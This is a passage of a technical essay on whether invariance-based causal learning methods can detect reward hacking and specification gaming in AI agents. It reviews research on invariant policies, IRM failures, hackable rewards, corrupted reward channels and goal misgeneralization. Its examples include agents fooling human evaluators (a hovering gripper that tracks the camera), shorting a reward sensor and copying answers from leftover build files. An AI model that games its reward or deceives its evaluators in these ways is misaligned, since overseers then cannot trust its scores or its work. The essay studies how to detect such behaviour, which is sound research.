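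Their main example involves a hidden cause. In a simplified version, a doctor chooses between two drugs for patients who differ in an unmeasured genetic factor U. The benefit of one drug is U and that of the other is −U. A blood marker equals U plus noise on one continent and −U plus noise on another, where U and the noise both have a variance of 1. A doctor who learns from the first continent will give the first drug when the marker is positive and the second drug otherwise, for an average benefit of about 0.56. On the other continent, the same rule has an average benefit of about −0.56. Ignoring the marker would give an average of zero on both.

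The full example includes another measurement, such as the patient's weight, which affects the benefit of each drug in the same way in every environment, so a policy can safely use it. Saengkyongam and colleagues call a set of observations invariant if, when the policy uses only those observations, the distribution of the reward given them is the same in every environment. In this example, the weight alone is invariant, and any set that includes the marker is not.

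Such sets are harder to find here than in invariant causal prediction, because the doctors who produced the data may have used the marker to choose drugs. Their choices would then differ between the continents, and so would the rewards of patients with the same weight. Saengkyongam and colleagues therefore resample the records to imitate data from a policy that ignores the marker, and test the resampled data for invariance.

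They prove that the best invariant policy does at least as well, in every environment, as always choosing the same action. It also has the highest worst-case reward of any policy if the possible environments differ enough. Roughly, this means that for every environment there is another that looks the same to the agent, but in which observations like the marker carry no information about the hidden cause. They also assume that any invariance in the training environments holds in the new ones.

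In a simulation, researchers trained one policy on the invariant observation and another on both observations, using 10,000 data points from either two or six environments. They then tested both policies in new environments and measured their regret, which is how much less reward a policy earns than the best policy for each environment. Only the invariant policy's worst-case regret had an upper limit, whether there were two training environments or six. The other policy could do much worse in environments unlike those it had trained on.

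In that simulation, the researchers told the learner which observation was invariant. In a second one, the learner had to identify it from between 1,000 and 81,000 data points. The test usually accepted the right set, and it rejected the others more often as the data grew. With the same total amount of data, it rejected the wrong sets more reliably when the data came from more environments.

This method assumes that the relation between the observations and the reward is invariant. Patients, including their hidden characteristics, may differ between environments, but the reward formula is the same everywhere and the method takes it as correct. Repairing a scorer breaks the invariance assumption, as it does in invariant causal prediction.

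Another result makes the theory a poor fit for exploits. Under the paper's assumptions, if a set of observations is invariant for one policy that uses only that set, it is invariant for all such policies, so researchers need to test only one. But a robot that walks and a robot that stamps can use the same joint angles. If fixing the contact bug reduces the reward for stamping but not for walking, the two policies differ in a way that the assumptions rule out. A tester looking for an exploit needs to know about the strategy, but the theory treats invariance as a property of the observations.

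Saengkyongam and colleagues also show that if the agent observes every relevant variable, ordinary training on the pooled data already gives the best worst-case reward. The danger in their theory is that an agent misjudges how much reward its actions will earn in a new environment, but an agent with a good exploit may judge that accurately.

### When only the effect of an action stays the same

Requiring the whole distribution of the reward to stay the same is often too strict. Patients in one hospital may recover better than patients in another with or without a treatment, even though the treatment helps both groups equally. Saengkyongam, Pfister and colleagues (2023), in *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, propose a weaker condition called effect-invariance, which requires only that a treatment's average effect, given the chosen observations, be the same in every environment.

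In their example, the outcome is:

- Y = 2e + X + U + T(1 + X) + noise

Here e is 1 in one environment and −1 in the other, T is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the rest, X is an observed characteristic and U is a hidden one. For patients with X = 0, the average outcome in the first environment is 2 without treatment and 3 with it. In the second, it is −2 without treatment and −1 with it. The outcomes differ between environments, but the treatment adds 1 in both. In general, it adds 1 + X, so a doctor in either environment should treat everyone whose X is above −1. On simulated data, a test for full invariance rejected X (p = 0.01), while a test for effect-invariance did not (p = 0.64).

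The guarantees are similar to those for invariant policies. In a new environment, the best effect-invariant policy does at least as well as giving everyone the same treatment, if the effects that were stable in training remain stable. With a further assumption about how much environments can differ, it also has the best worst-case performance. The specified outcome is again assumed to be the right one to improve.

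Effect-invariance suits patched environments better than full invariance does, because a patch can shift every score. Suppose a developer removes leftover build files from a programming environment, which makes all solutions, even honest ones, run more slowly and score slightly lower. A tester could allow for this by comparing the suspected strategy with a reference solution known to be honest. If both scores fall equally, the gap between them stays the same, but if the suspected strategy was copying from the build files, the gap should change.

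The paper also mentions an even weaker condition, close to Sonar and colleagues' principle, which requires only that the best action stay the same. This condition is too weak for the paper's guarantees, and it could miss an exploit. If a patch to CoastRunners reduced the advantage of circling from 20 percent to 5 percent, circling would still be the best action, even though its effect on the score had changed.

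### Later methods

Recent work still concentrates on what agents observe. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains an agent to act consistently on original and perturbed images. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes methods that learn features whose relation to future reward is the same in every environment. These methods predict the reward for the current step plus an estimate of the rewards to come, so any flaw in the specified reward is part of what they predict. If the flaw is present in every training environment, its relation to the features can be the same in all of them.

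Some methods do handle changes in circumstances. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), a thesis, distinguishes research on diverse observations from research on environments in which part of the causal mechanism has changed, such as the strength of gravity. A patched contact bug is much more like a change in gravity than a change in camera angle. But that research aims to help agents perform well after the change, while a tester looking for exploits hopes that some agents will fail.

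## The view that invariance methods fail even for predictors

Invariance methods for predictors were also meant to make models perform well after a change, and critics doubt that they achieve even that. The critics have proved theorems about when invariant risk minimization (IRM) relies on spurious features, and have run benchmarks on which ordinary training (ERM) does at least as well. If IRM can't detect a spurious feature in a table of medical records, there is little reason to expect the same idea to detect an exploit.

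### More spurious features than environments

In the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, the learner sees a mixture of invariant features and environmental features, whose relation to the label differs between environments. The learner has unlimited data, so a small sample cannot explain any failure.

When the mixture is linear, the result depends on the number of training environments, E, and the number of dimensions of the environmental features, d_e. If E is greater than d_e, IRM's solution is the best invariant predictor, apart from rare coincidences. Otherwise, its solution relies on environmental features.

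For example, suppose there are two environmental features and two training environments. The features cluster around the label times (2, 0) in one environment and the label times (0, 2) in the other, with a variance of 1 in both. Each feature therefore predicts the label in only one environment. A method that selects whole variables, as invariant causal prediction (ICP) does, would reject each feature alone and the two together.

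But IRM can combine features. Take the direction (1, 1)/√2, which means adding the two features and dividing by √2. When the label is +1, the average of this combined feature is:

- (2 + 0)/√2 ≈ 1.41 in the first environment
- (0 + 2)/√2 ≈ 1.41 in the second environment

The variance is 1 in both environments, so the combined feature has exactly the same relation to the label in each, although it is purely environmental. Its sign matches the label 92 percent of the time. In a new environment where the features cluster around the label times (−2, 0), the combined feature averages −1.41 times the label, and its sign matches only 8 percent of the time.

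Now add one invariant feature, which has an average of 1 when the label is +1, an average of −1 when it is −1, and a variance of 1. The best rules have these accuracies:

| Features used | Training environments | New environment |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature | 84% | 84% |
| Combined environmental feature | 92% | 8% |
| Both | 96% | 28% |

All three rules satisfy IRM's condition, and IRM picks the one with the smallest training error, which uses both features. The condition makes no difference here, because ERM restricted to linear rules would learn the same rule. The two environments are mirror images, so ERM would weight the two environmental features equally.

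The rule that uses only the combined feature is an instance of another result by Rosenfeld and colleagues. If E is no greater than d_e, there is generally a predictor that satisfies IRM's condition without using any invariant features. This predictor beats the best invariant predictor in every training environment where the environmental signal is strong enough.

Training on the new environment too would solve the problem. A direction (a, b) would then need the same average in all three environments, so 2a = 2b = −2a, which is true only if a and b are both zero. In general, each additional environment removes one of the directions that look invariant, until none is left.

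Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data such as images to have far more environmental features than training environments. Colored MNIST was unusually easy by this measure, since it had one spurious feature, colour, and two training environments.

They also tested the threshold on artificial data with six environmental features and three invariant ones. A classifier could reach 71.9 percent accuracy using the invariant features and 99.8 percent using the environmental ones. With up to six training environments, IRM did about as well as ERM, and both failed badly when the relation between the environmental features and the label was reversed, although IRM succeeded in a few runs with exactly six. With more than six, IRM did much better than ERM after the reversal. However, the data came from the same model as the theorem, and they had to tune IRM carefully to stop it from collapsing to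 the ERM solution.

Ahuja and others responded to such failures with IB-IRM, a version of IRM that adds an information bottleneck, which limits how much information the learned features may carry. This can help remove features that the predictor doesn't need. But in the example above, the combined feature is a single number, like the invariant one, and it predicts the label better, so a limit on information gives no obvious reason to prefer the invariant feature.

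### Predictors that only look invariant

When the mixture isn't linear, having more environments than environmental features is no longer enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues draw a ball around the center of each cluster of environmental features in training, large enough to contain nearly all the data from that cluster. They then construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features inside the balls but uses all the features outside them, as ERM would.

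The share of training data outside the balls shrinks exponentially as the number of environmental features grows. With 100 such features and balls whose radius is 1.4 times the typical distance of a data point from the centre, the share is at most about four in a million. The penalty in IRMv1, the practical approximation of IRM, is tiny because the predictor is invariant on almost all the data. On the few remaining points, it uses extra information and makes smaller errors, so it can score better overall than the invariant predictor.

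In a new environment that is far enough from all the balls, nearly every data point falls outside them and the predictor acts like ERM. If the environmental features there point strongly enough to the wrong label, the predictor is wrong about 97.5 percent of the time or more, under some further conditions. An agent could likewise behave properly in any environment that resembles its training environments and use an exploit elsewhere.

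The theorem shows that such a predictor exists and scores well, but not that training would find it. Kamath and colleagues point out that the construction relies on training environments that barely overlap, which lets the predictor memorise them. They cite Ahuja, Wang and others, who argue that IRM can have an advantage over ERM only if the environments overlap a good deal. Rosenfeld and colleagues agree that IRM would generalise if the training environments covered the whole range of possible ones, but they expect ERM would do just as well in that case.

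### The gap between IRM and IRMv1

IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling all the predictions would help. Kamath and colleagues show what this check can miss, using their two-input version of Colored MNIST, in which the digit and the colour are each +1 or −1. In their example, the digit disagrees with the label 10 percent of the time in every environment. The colour disagrees 20 percent of the time in one training environment, 25 percent in the other and 90 percent in the test environment. The digit predicts the label better than the colour even in training, so one might expect this task to be easier than the original.

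IRM in its exact form predicts 0.8 when the digit is +1, whatever the colour. IRMv1 with an unlimited penalty predicts 0.96 if the colour is also +1, but only 0.29 if the colour is −1. ERM's predictions for the same two inputs are 0.94 and 0.45, so IRMv1 relies on colour even more than ERM does. The losses, which are half the average squared error, are:

| Method | Training, colour wrong 20% | Training, colour wrong 25% | Test, colour wrong 90% |
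|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, unlimited penalty | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predicting 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The penalty allows this because two mistakes cancel. In the environment where the colour is wrong 20 percent of the time, the best prediction is 0.95 when digit and colour are both +1, and 0.38 when only the digit is. IRMv1's 0.96 is slightly too high for a common case, and its 0.29 is much too low for a rarer one. Scaling all the predictions up or down would help in one case and do equal harm in the other, so the slope is zero. Adjusting the two cases separately would reduce the error, but IRMv1, unlike exact IRM, leaves out classifiers that can do this.

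Adding more environments of the same kind doesn't help, because the predictor's mistakes cancel out however often the colour is wrong, so it satisfies IRMv1's condition in all of them. It also has a lower loss than the truly invariant predictor in any environment where the colour is wrong less than about 28 percent of the time.

The example is less alarming if we measure only accuracy. All of these predictors except the constant one predict the sign that the digit indicates, so they are right 90 percent of the time in every environment, including the test. Their reliance on colour affects only how confident they are.

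The failure was also milder with neural networks and real images. Kamath and colleagues trained each method 100 times with random settings, and IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss on this version of the task. IRMv1 clearly beat ERM on the original Colored MNIST. But IRM's good result in the original paper depended partly on choosing the settings by accuracy in the test environment. When they chose the settings using only the training environments, the selected model did notably worse in the test environment than one that always predicts zero.

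### Small samples and competing invariances

These calculations assume unlimited data. In a finite sample, chance makes every relation differ slightly between environments, even the relation between a true cause and its effect. ICP uses statistical tests that allow for such differences, but IRM's condition is exact.

Kamath and colleagues illustrate this with three environments in which the digit is wrong 25 percent of the time and the colour is wrong 10, 20 and 30 percent of the time. With an unlimited penalty, IRMv1 correctly ignores the colour. But when they change each of these rates by at most half a percentage point, to imitate the effect of sampling, IRMv1 predicts zero for every input. A moderate penalty works despite the noise, but nobody has a principled way to choose its size.

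Identifying every invariant relation is not always enough either. In another of their examples, two features each have a stable relation to the label, but no stable rule uses both. Predicting from the first gives a loss of 0.47 in every environment, while predicting from the second gives a slightly lower loss in all the training environments but as much as 0.50 elsewhere. IRM selects the second because it chooses between them based only on training loss.

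Kamath and colleagues also have a more encouraging result for inputs with finitely many possible values. If the probabilities vary very smoothly from one environment to the next (as an analytic function of some parameters), almost any two training environments are enough for exact IRM to find which predictors are invariant across the whole family of environments. This doesn't contradict the threshold from Rosenfeld's team, which is for continuous features. The corresponding result for continuous inputs requires a whole region of training environments, as does the result for IRMv1 even with finitely many input values.

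### Searching for invariant sets

ICP avoids IRM's approximations by testing every subset of the variables, but the number of subsets doubles with each new variable. A set of 40 variables has more than a trillion subsets.

*Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proves that this difficulty is inherent in the problem. The paper considers two environments and assumes that the learner knows all the variances and covariances exactly. The question is whether any set of variables has best linear weights that are the same in both environments and not all zero.

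This question is NP-hard. A method that always answered it quickly would also quickly solve a large class of other problems, such as deciding whether some choice of "true" and "false" for the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. Computer scientists have looked for such a method for decades, and most believe none exists. Gu and colleagues prove the result by turning logical formulas into pairs of environments, so that each solution of the formula corresponds to one invariant set.

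The problem remains hard even when the environments fully determine the answer, rather than leaving many invariant sets with no way to choose between them. It also remains hard when the weights of every non-invariant set differ a great deal between environments. By comparison, finding the best predictor for the pooled data takes only routine arithmetic.

It is also easy to check a given set by running a regression in each environment and comparing the weights. A tester who suspects a particular exploit has a task more like this, because the strategy already exists and the tester only has to find out whether it keeps working. The hardness result is a much bigger problem for someone who wants to train an agent that avoids exploits from the start.

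NP-hardness also concerns the worst case, and many real problems are easier. Gu and colleagues propose a faster method that fits the pooled data but adds a penalty for each variable. The penalty is larger if including the variable makes the best predictions differ more between environments. With no penalty, the method is the same as ERM. A large penalty leads it to the invariant solution if the relations among the variables are simple enough. Intermediate penalties reduce the weight on suspicious variables without dropping them.

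### What it costs to drop a feature

Dropping every spurious feature can make predictions worse. In an example from Gu and colleagues, a model has to tell cows from camels. Cows appear on grass and camels on sand in 95 percent of the pictures in one environment and 70 percent in another. Because these percentages differ, an invariant model ignores the background. That is the best choice if all the cows in the next environment are on sand. But wherever the background still matches the animal more than half the time, the model loses useful information by ignoring it.

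Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give this as one of two reasons ERM often beats invariance methods on realistic benchmarks. The other is that the available training environments usually don't reveal which features are invariant.

They study whether a few labelled examples from the new environment can help. Suppose a doctor wants to predict skin cancer in a population with a different skin tone, and knows the disease's main causes and two of its symptoms. One symptom looks different in the new population, and the other might. Using only the causes is safe, but if the second symptom hasn't changed, including it should give better predictions. The doctor has to choose between using the causes alone and adding the second symptom.

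For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues prove that the labelled examples are enough to identify the better candidate if the candidates differ enough in how well they predict in the new environment. The difference must be at least roughly a constant times log(number of candidates) divided by the number of labelled examples. There must also be plenty of data from the old environment, and the distribution of the features must not change too much in the new one. If the difference is much smaller, no method can reliably do as well as the better candidate.

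In favourable cases, causal knowledge can reduce the number of examples a learner needs to one proportional to the number of features. Without it, the learner would need that number divided by the acceptable error, which is far more when the error must be small. The gaps between candidates are wider when the environments differ more, so causal knowledge is most useful after a big change.

### Comparisons with ordinary training

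*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) is an influential early comparison of methods for generalising to new environments, using a range of image datasets. The methods included IRM and risk extrapolation (REx), which penalises differences in error between environments. No method systematically beat ERM. Kamath and colleagues conclude from this that, with the networks of the time and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), ERM was as good as the best methods in practice.

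That comparison tested particular algorithms, which might fail even if causal features do generalise better. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the features directly. They used 16 prediction tasks on tabular data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset covered several domains, such as different groups of people, so they could train models in some domains and test them in others.

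For each task, they consulted existing research and labelled a feature "causal" if it almost certainly influenced the target and the reverse was hard to argue. A wider set of "arguably causal" features also included those that might plausibly be causes. In the diabetes task, where the domains were racial groups, there were 25 features:

- Four were causal, including education and former smoking.
- Another 13 were arguably causal, such as obesity and diet, which can contribute to diabetes but can also change after a diagnosis.
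- Six were probably effects of diabetes or of its treatment, such as hypertension.

The researchers trained many kinds of models on each set of features, with 50 rounds of tuning for each method. They chose the models that were most accurate on held-out data from the training domains, then tested them in the new domain. In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature did better in new domains than models restricted to causal or arguably causal features. The restricted models' accuracy also fell at least as much between domains. Using the target's effects as features alongside its causes improved accuracy in new domains, although invariance theory treats effects as riskier.

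Only eight of the tasks had enough training domains for methods such as IRM, REx and IB-IRM. These methods typically did about as well as ordinary models restricted to causal or arguably causal features, so they had no advantage over an ordinary model with all the features. Algorithms for finding causes, including ICP, either failed to run or selected variables that predicted no better than those the researchers chose.

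The 16 tasks are a much better test than Colored MNIST of whether these methods help with ordinary data, because nobody designed the data to suit the methods. But the causal labels come from expert judgement, and many causes may be missing from the tables. Nastl and Hardt checked that the results didn't depend on the classification of any single feature. Without claiming to have refuted the theory, they conclude that its assumptions probably don't hold in data like these, and that supporters of causal methods should provide real datasets where the methods succeed.

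### Whether the benchmarks contain spurious features

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*. They looked again at three of the tasks with the largest gaps between causal and all-feature models: income, public health coverage and voting. For each feature, they checked how much its relation to the target changed between domains.

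Nastl and Hardt had called many of the features with the largest changes causal or arguably causal. In the income task, these included place of birth and race. Many of the non-causal features barely changed, and removing such stable features loses information for no benefit. The experiment had compared causes with non-causes, not invariant features with spurious ones.

I find this convincing as an explanation of the results, but it doesn't rescue the methods.

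Experts had carefully picked the causal features, but many of them still turned out to be unstable. Machlanski and colleagues suggest that the experts mislabelled some features or that hidden variables affected both the features and the target. A tester deciding which parts of a simulator belong to the task could make similar mistakes.

To show when causal features do help, Machlanski and colleagues generated artificial data in which the target is the sum of a causal part, a non-causal part and noise. They multiplied the non-causal part by a factor s, which was 1 in training and either 1 or −1 in the test. Changing s to −1 reverses the relation between the non-causal part and the target. The model with all the features performed best when s stayed at 1, and the model with only the causal feature performed best when s was −1.

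A small calculation shows how large the change has to be. Suppose the non-causal part and the noise each have a variance of 1 and there is unlimited training data. The causal model then has an average squared error of s² + 1, and the model with all the features has an error of (1 − s)² + 1:

| Relation in the test | Causal feature only | All features |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (s = 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Half as strong (s = 0.5) | 1.25 | 1.25 |
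| Gone (s = 0) | 1 | 2 |
| Reversed (s = −1) | 2 | 5 |

The causal model does better only if the non-causal relation loses more than half its strength. On a benchmark with milder changes, ERM will do better even if some of the features are spurious. Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo discussed a condition of this kind, "spurious correlation reversal", in a 2024 paper on using such datasets to evaluate causal methods. Nastl and Hardt found much the same in their own artificial data, where causal features gave the best accuracy in new domains only after a strong shift.

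People who collect data from different states or hospitals have to accept whatever differences they find, and these are often mild. Someone testing for exploits can deliberately make much bigger changes. For example, deleting a repository's later history completely removes it as a source of answers. The poor record of invariance methods on natural data is therefore weaker evidence against tests that use deliberate changes.

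## The view that an exploit is a real cause of the reward

Even an invariance method that worked perfectly for predictors might fail to catch exploits. A classifier that recognises cows by the grass relies on the wrong feature, although the label "cow" is right. But when evaluators approve of a hand that hovers in front of an object, the label itself is wrong. The agent is not mistaken about what earns approval, because hovering does earn it.

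If an invariance method targets the specified reward, it should identify an exploit as one of the reward's causes. A perfect method would discard features that merely correlated with approval, such as the object's colour, and keep the hovering. Krakovna and colleagues attribute specification gaming to a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm, and add that a very good algorithm may find an exploit that a poorer one would miss. An invariance method changes the algorithm without correcting the specification.

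Exploits also fit badly into the taxonomy of Geirhos and colleagues, who nevertheless count reward hacking as a kind of shortcut. A shortcut gets the training examples right and fails later. The hovering hand fails at the intended objective from the first clip, but it may never fail to earn the specified reward.

### The gripper as a causal graph

A causal graph of the grasping task needs only three equations:

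- Looks held ← held, or hand on the line from the camera to the object
- Specified reward ← looks held
- Intended objective ← held

The evaluators see only a clip, so only its appearance can affect their approval. A real grasp looks like one from any useful angle, whereas a hand hovering in front of an object seems to hold it only from the camera's position.

Suppose the evaluators approve exactly when the object looks held. The graph then gives these results for a hand that holds the object and a hand that hovers in a fixed place:

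| Change | Holding: specified reward | Holding: objective | Hovering: specified reward | Hovering: objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dimmer light | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly heavier object | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Object of another colour | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Camera moved to the side | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the first four rows, a tester who sees only the specified reward cannot tell the two strategies apart, and testing more colours would not help. Moving the camera would distinguish them. A tester would think to try this because they know that the intended objective, grasping, is a relation between a hand and an object that does not involve the camera, and no amount of approval data contains that knowledge.

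A tester could also happen to move the camera while trying many random changes. But the result would only show that one strategy no longer earned approval. The tester would still have to decide whether the strategy or the new camera angle was at fault.

The problem gets worse if the agent can see where the camera is. The direct cause of approval is that the object looks held, and this relation is the same for every camera position. Invariant causal prediction, with approval as its target, would correctly identify "looks held" as the cause. An agent that relied on this cause could move its hand into the new line of sight whenever the camera moved and keep its reward in every row of the table. To detect this, the tester has to change how reliably looking held indicates being held, for example by adding depth cues, as OpenAI did, or by showing the evaluators two views at once.

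### Two reward functions

The table needs a column for each reward because an exploit is a disagreement between them. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, build this into their definition. Let J₁(π) be the average total reward that a policy π earns under one reward function, and J₂(π) what it earns under another. The two functions are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ for which:

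- J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Moving from π to π′ raises one reward and lowers the other. The definition is relative to an environment and a set of policies.

Holding and hovering both earn a specified reward of 1, and ties don't count, so these two behaviors alone don't make the grasping rewards hackable. But suppose there is also a clumsy hold that partly hides the object, and evaluators approve of it only 80 percent of the time. Switching from the clumsy hold to hovering raises the specified reward from 0.8 to 1 and lowers the objective from 1 to 0.

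Skalse and colleagues use the example of a robot that cleans some of the rooms in a house. Suppose it earns 1 point for each room it cleans. One owner values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 2. Another owner agrees about the attic and the bedroom but values a clean kitchen at 3.

| Rooms cleaned | Specified reward | Value to the first owner | Value to the second owner |
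|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

For the first owner, cleaning more rooms is never worse than cleaning fewer, so the specified reward is unhackable. For the second owner it is hackable, because the robot gets more reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom than for cleaning the kitchen, even though this owner would prefer the kitchen cleaned. The robot, the house and the specified reward are the same in both cases, so no one could tell from a complete record of every policy's specified reward which owner the robot was working for.

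Even the first owner is safe only if the robot never acts at random. If it always cleans the attic and cleans the bedroom one time in ten, it earns 1.1 points on average, more than it earns for cleaning the kitchen, but its work is worth only 1.15 to the owner, compared with 2 for the kitchen. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if a robot can choose among all policies, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy the same way or one of them gives every policy the same value.

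By this standard, almost every imperfect reward is hackable, and the paper acknowledges that its definition is arguably too strict. It also notes that a hackable reward is far from guaranteed to be hacked. The theorem is of limited use to a tester because it shows that some bad pair of policies exists, but not whether a particular strategy belongs to one.

A theorem in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) is closer to the tester's situation, because it concerns an agent that observes only a reward that may be false. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward. The robot can't tell whether the false reward is the one for standing in the shower or the one for baking cakes.

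The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror world that has the same observed rewards, but where each true reward r is replaced by 1 − r. The robot sees the same data in both worlds, so it behaves the same way, and its true rewards over t steps in the two worlds add up to t. Everitt and colleagues conclude that, if every kind of corruption is possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. They find this unsurprising, because allowing every kind of corruption removes any connection between the observed reward and the true one. The tester therefore has to assume something about how the scorer can go wrong.

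### When the reward is right

The comparison with shortcuts works much better when the specified reward is correct and the agent learns the wrong goal from it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that keep their skills in a new setting but use them to pursue the wrong goal. One experiment uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

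In CoinRun, the coin causes the reward, and the right-hand end of the level is only correlated with the coin, as grass is with cows. Langosco and colleagues suggest that learning invariant predictors might help a model learn "the true cause of the reward it receives". The designers wanted the CoinRun agent to pursue that cause, but in the grasping task, the cause of the reward is how the clip looks.

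In CoinRun, a tester who moves the coin can also detect the failure from the score, without a second scorer. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent with a misspecified reward scores highly while doing something unintended, whereas an agent that has learned the wrong goal scores poorly once the setting changes.

The drop can be smaller than expected, because an agent that ignores the coin sometimes runs into it by accident. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50 percent. Someone who saw only the first figure might think the agent was looking for the coin and often failing to reach it.

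More varied training can correct the agent. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the results. In those levels, running to the end without the coin earns nothing. The game already generated new levels automatically, but that kind of variety had not been enough. Someone still has to choose the right change, as in the grasping task, but once they have moved the coin, the specified reward correctly scores whatever the agent does. In the grasping task, by contrast, if 2 percent of the clips showed an object of a new colour, the evaluators would still approve of hovering in those clips.

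*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes another case in which the reward is correct. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, and it learned to do so by following an expert partner. The researchers then paired it with a partner that visited them in the wrong order. The agent kept following its partner and collecting negative reward, even though it could observe that reward.

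It isn't always clear whether the reward is right. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When the maze contained a red line and a yellow gem instead, it chose the gem 89 percent of the time. This is a mistake if the designer wanted lines, but not if the designer wanted yellow things. The training reward fits both, so we can't call the agent's choice wrong until someone specifies the reward in the new maze.

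### Legitimate strategies that fail

A tester can also make the opposite mistake and classify a strategy that does the task as an exploit. Suppose the tester replaces the object with one too heavy for the hand to hold. The hand that really grasps drops it and loses the evaluators' approval, while the hovering hand looks as convincing as before. A tester who thinks exploits are the strategies that fail after a change would call the grasping hand the exploit.

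The specified reward falls from 1 to 0 when the honest hand meets a heavy object, and also when a new camera angle exposes the hovering hand. A tester who records only the specified reward sees the same drop in both cases, although only the honest hand was achieving the objective before the change.

The agent that visited spheres is a real example. When Shah and colleagues flipped its view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map. In training, it had earned a correct reward by visiting the spheres in the right order, so the failure doesn't show that it had learned an exploit. Shah and colleagues don't count the failure as pursuit of a wrong goal either, because the agent no longer behaved coherently.

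Nearly every skill depends on some local facts. Skalse and colleagues mention an evolved circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of building its own oscillator. The circuit would presumably stop working if there were no computers nearby, but a radio receiver also stops working when nobody is broadcasting. If the designers had wanted a receiver, this failure would not count against the circuit. A tester can avoid wrongly counting such failures against a system only by choosing changes that leave the task possible and much the same.

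### Aiming at the intended objective

Defenders of the comparison can reply that the argument uses the wrong target. The target should be the intended objective, and the specified reward is only a measurement of it. On this view, approval is the spurious feature, because its relation to the objective changes between environments. The evaluators are like the thermometers in the hospital example, moving the camera is like changing the thermometer, and the hovering hand is like a patient who warms the thermometer on a radiator.

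*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a formal version of this idea. It starts from a *base policy*, an ordinary way of behaving that the designer had in mind. A specified reward is a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking happens when optimising such a proxy leads to less true reward than the base policy earns. For example, the designer of a traffic simulator might reward average speed in order to shorten commutes. Higher average speed goes with shorter commutes when typical human drivers are on the road, but the correlation breaks down when an agent optimises speed.

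The definition is easy to apply to the gripper. Suppose a clumsy hand produces 100 clips, each of which counts as one step:

- In 40, it holds the object and the evaluators approve.
- In 50, it doesn't hold the object and they disapprove.
- In 5, it holds the object but they disapprove.
- In 5, it only appears to hold the object and they approve.

The correlation between approval and holding is about 0.80, so approval is a good proxy for this hand. If training makes the hand always hover, approval rises from 45 percent to 100 percent and holding falls from 45 percent to zero. The new policy has changed which clips the evaluators see, and in those clips approval no longer tracks holding. In this sense, the agent itself creates the changed environment.

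This definition treats exploits much as shortcut researchers treat grass, but someone has to know the true reward to calculate the correlation. Laidlaw and colleagues could calculate it because they worked in settings where they had a true reward. They penalise a policy for straying from the situations and actions that are common under the base policy. They prove a lower bound on how much the true reward then improves, and the penalty can be weaker if the correlation is stronger. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains a policy against a whole set of rewards that correlate well enough with the true one. Neither method has to identify the exploit, but a penalty for unusual behaviour also discourages legitimate surprises like AlphaGo's Move 37.

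An earlier proposal, *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), tries to infer the objective. It treats a reward function as merely an observation about what its designer wants, which an agent should interpret in light of the training environment. If that environment contained no lava, for example, a reward that ignores lava is little evidence of whether the designer minds it. According to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that lead to truly good behaviour in training. This assumption makes sense for new kinds of terrain, but it fails for the gripper because the hand was already hovering in training.

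A patched scorer, such as a group of evaluators who can judge depth, adds information about the objective. Between the original scorer and the patched one, the relation of hovering to the reward changes, while that of holding stays stable. Hovering is therefore a spurious feature by the usual definition, even though it caused the original reward.

Everitt and colleagues show how much extra information is enough to identify the true reward. Their agent can learn about the reward for one situation while it is in another, for instance from a careful human evaluation back in the lab. One source that the agent knows to be reliable is enough. Otherwise, if at most q of the sources are corrupt, a majority vote among more than 2q sources gives the true reward. For the gripper, if hovering can fool at most one camera, three cameras are enough. But without such a limit, an agent can't distinguish a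 world without corruption from one where every source is consistently corrupt. For example, three cameras won't help if all the evaluators think that touching an object counts as grasping it.

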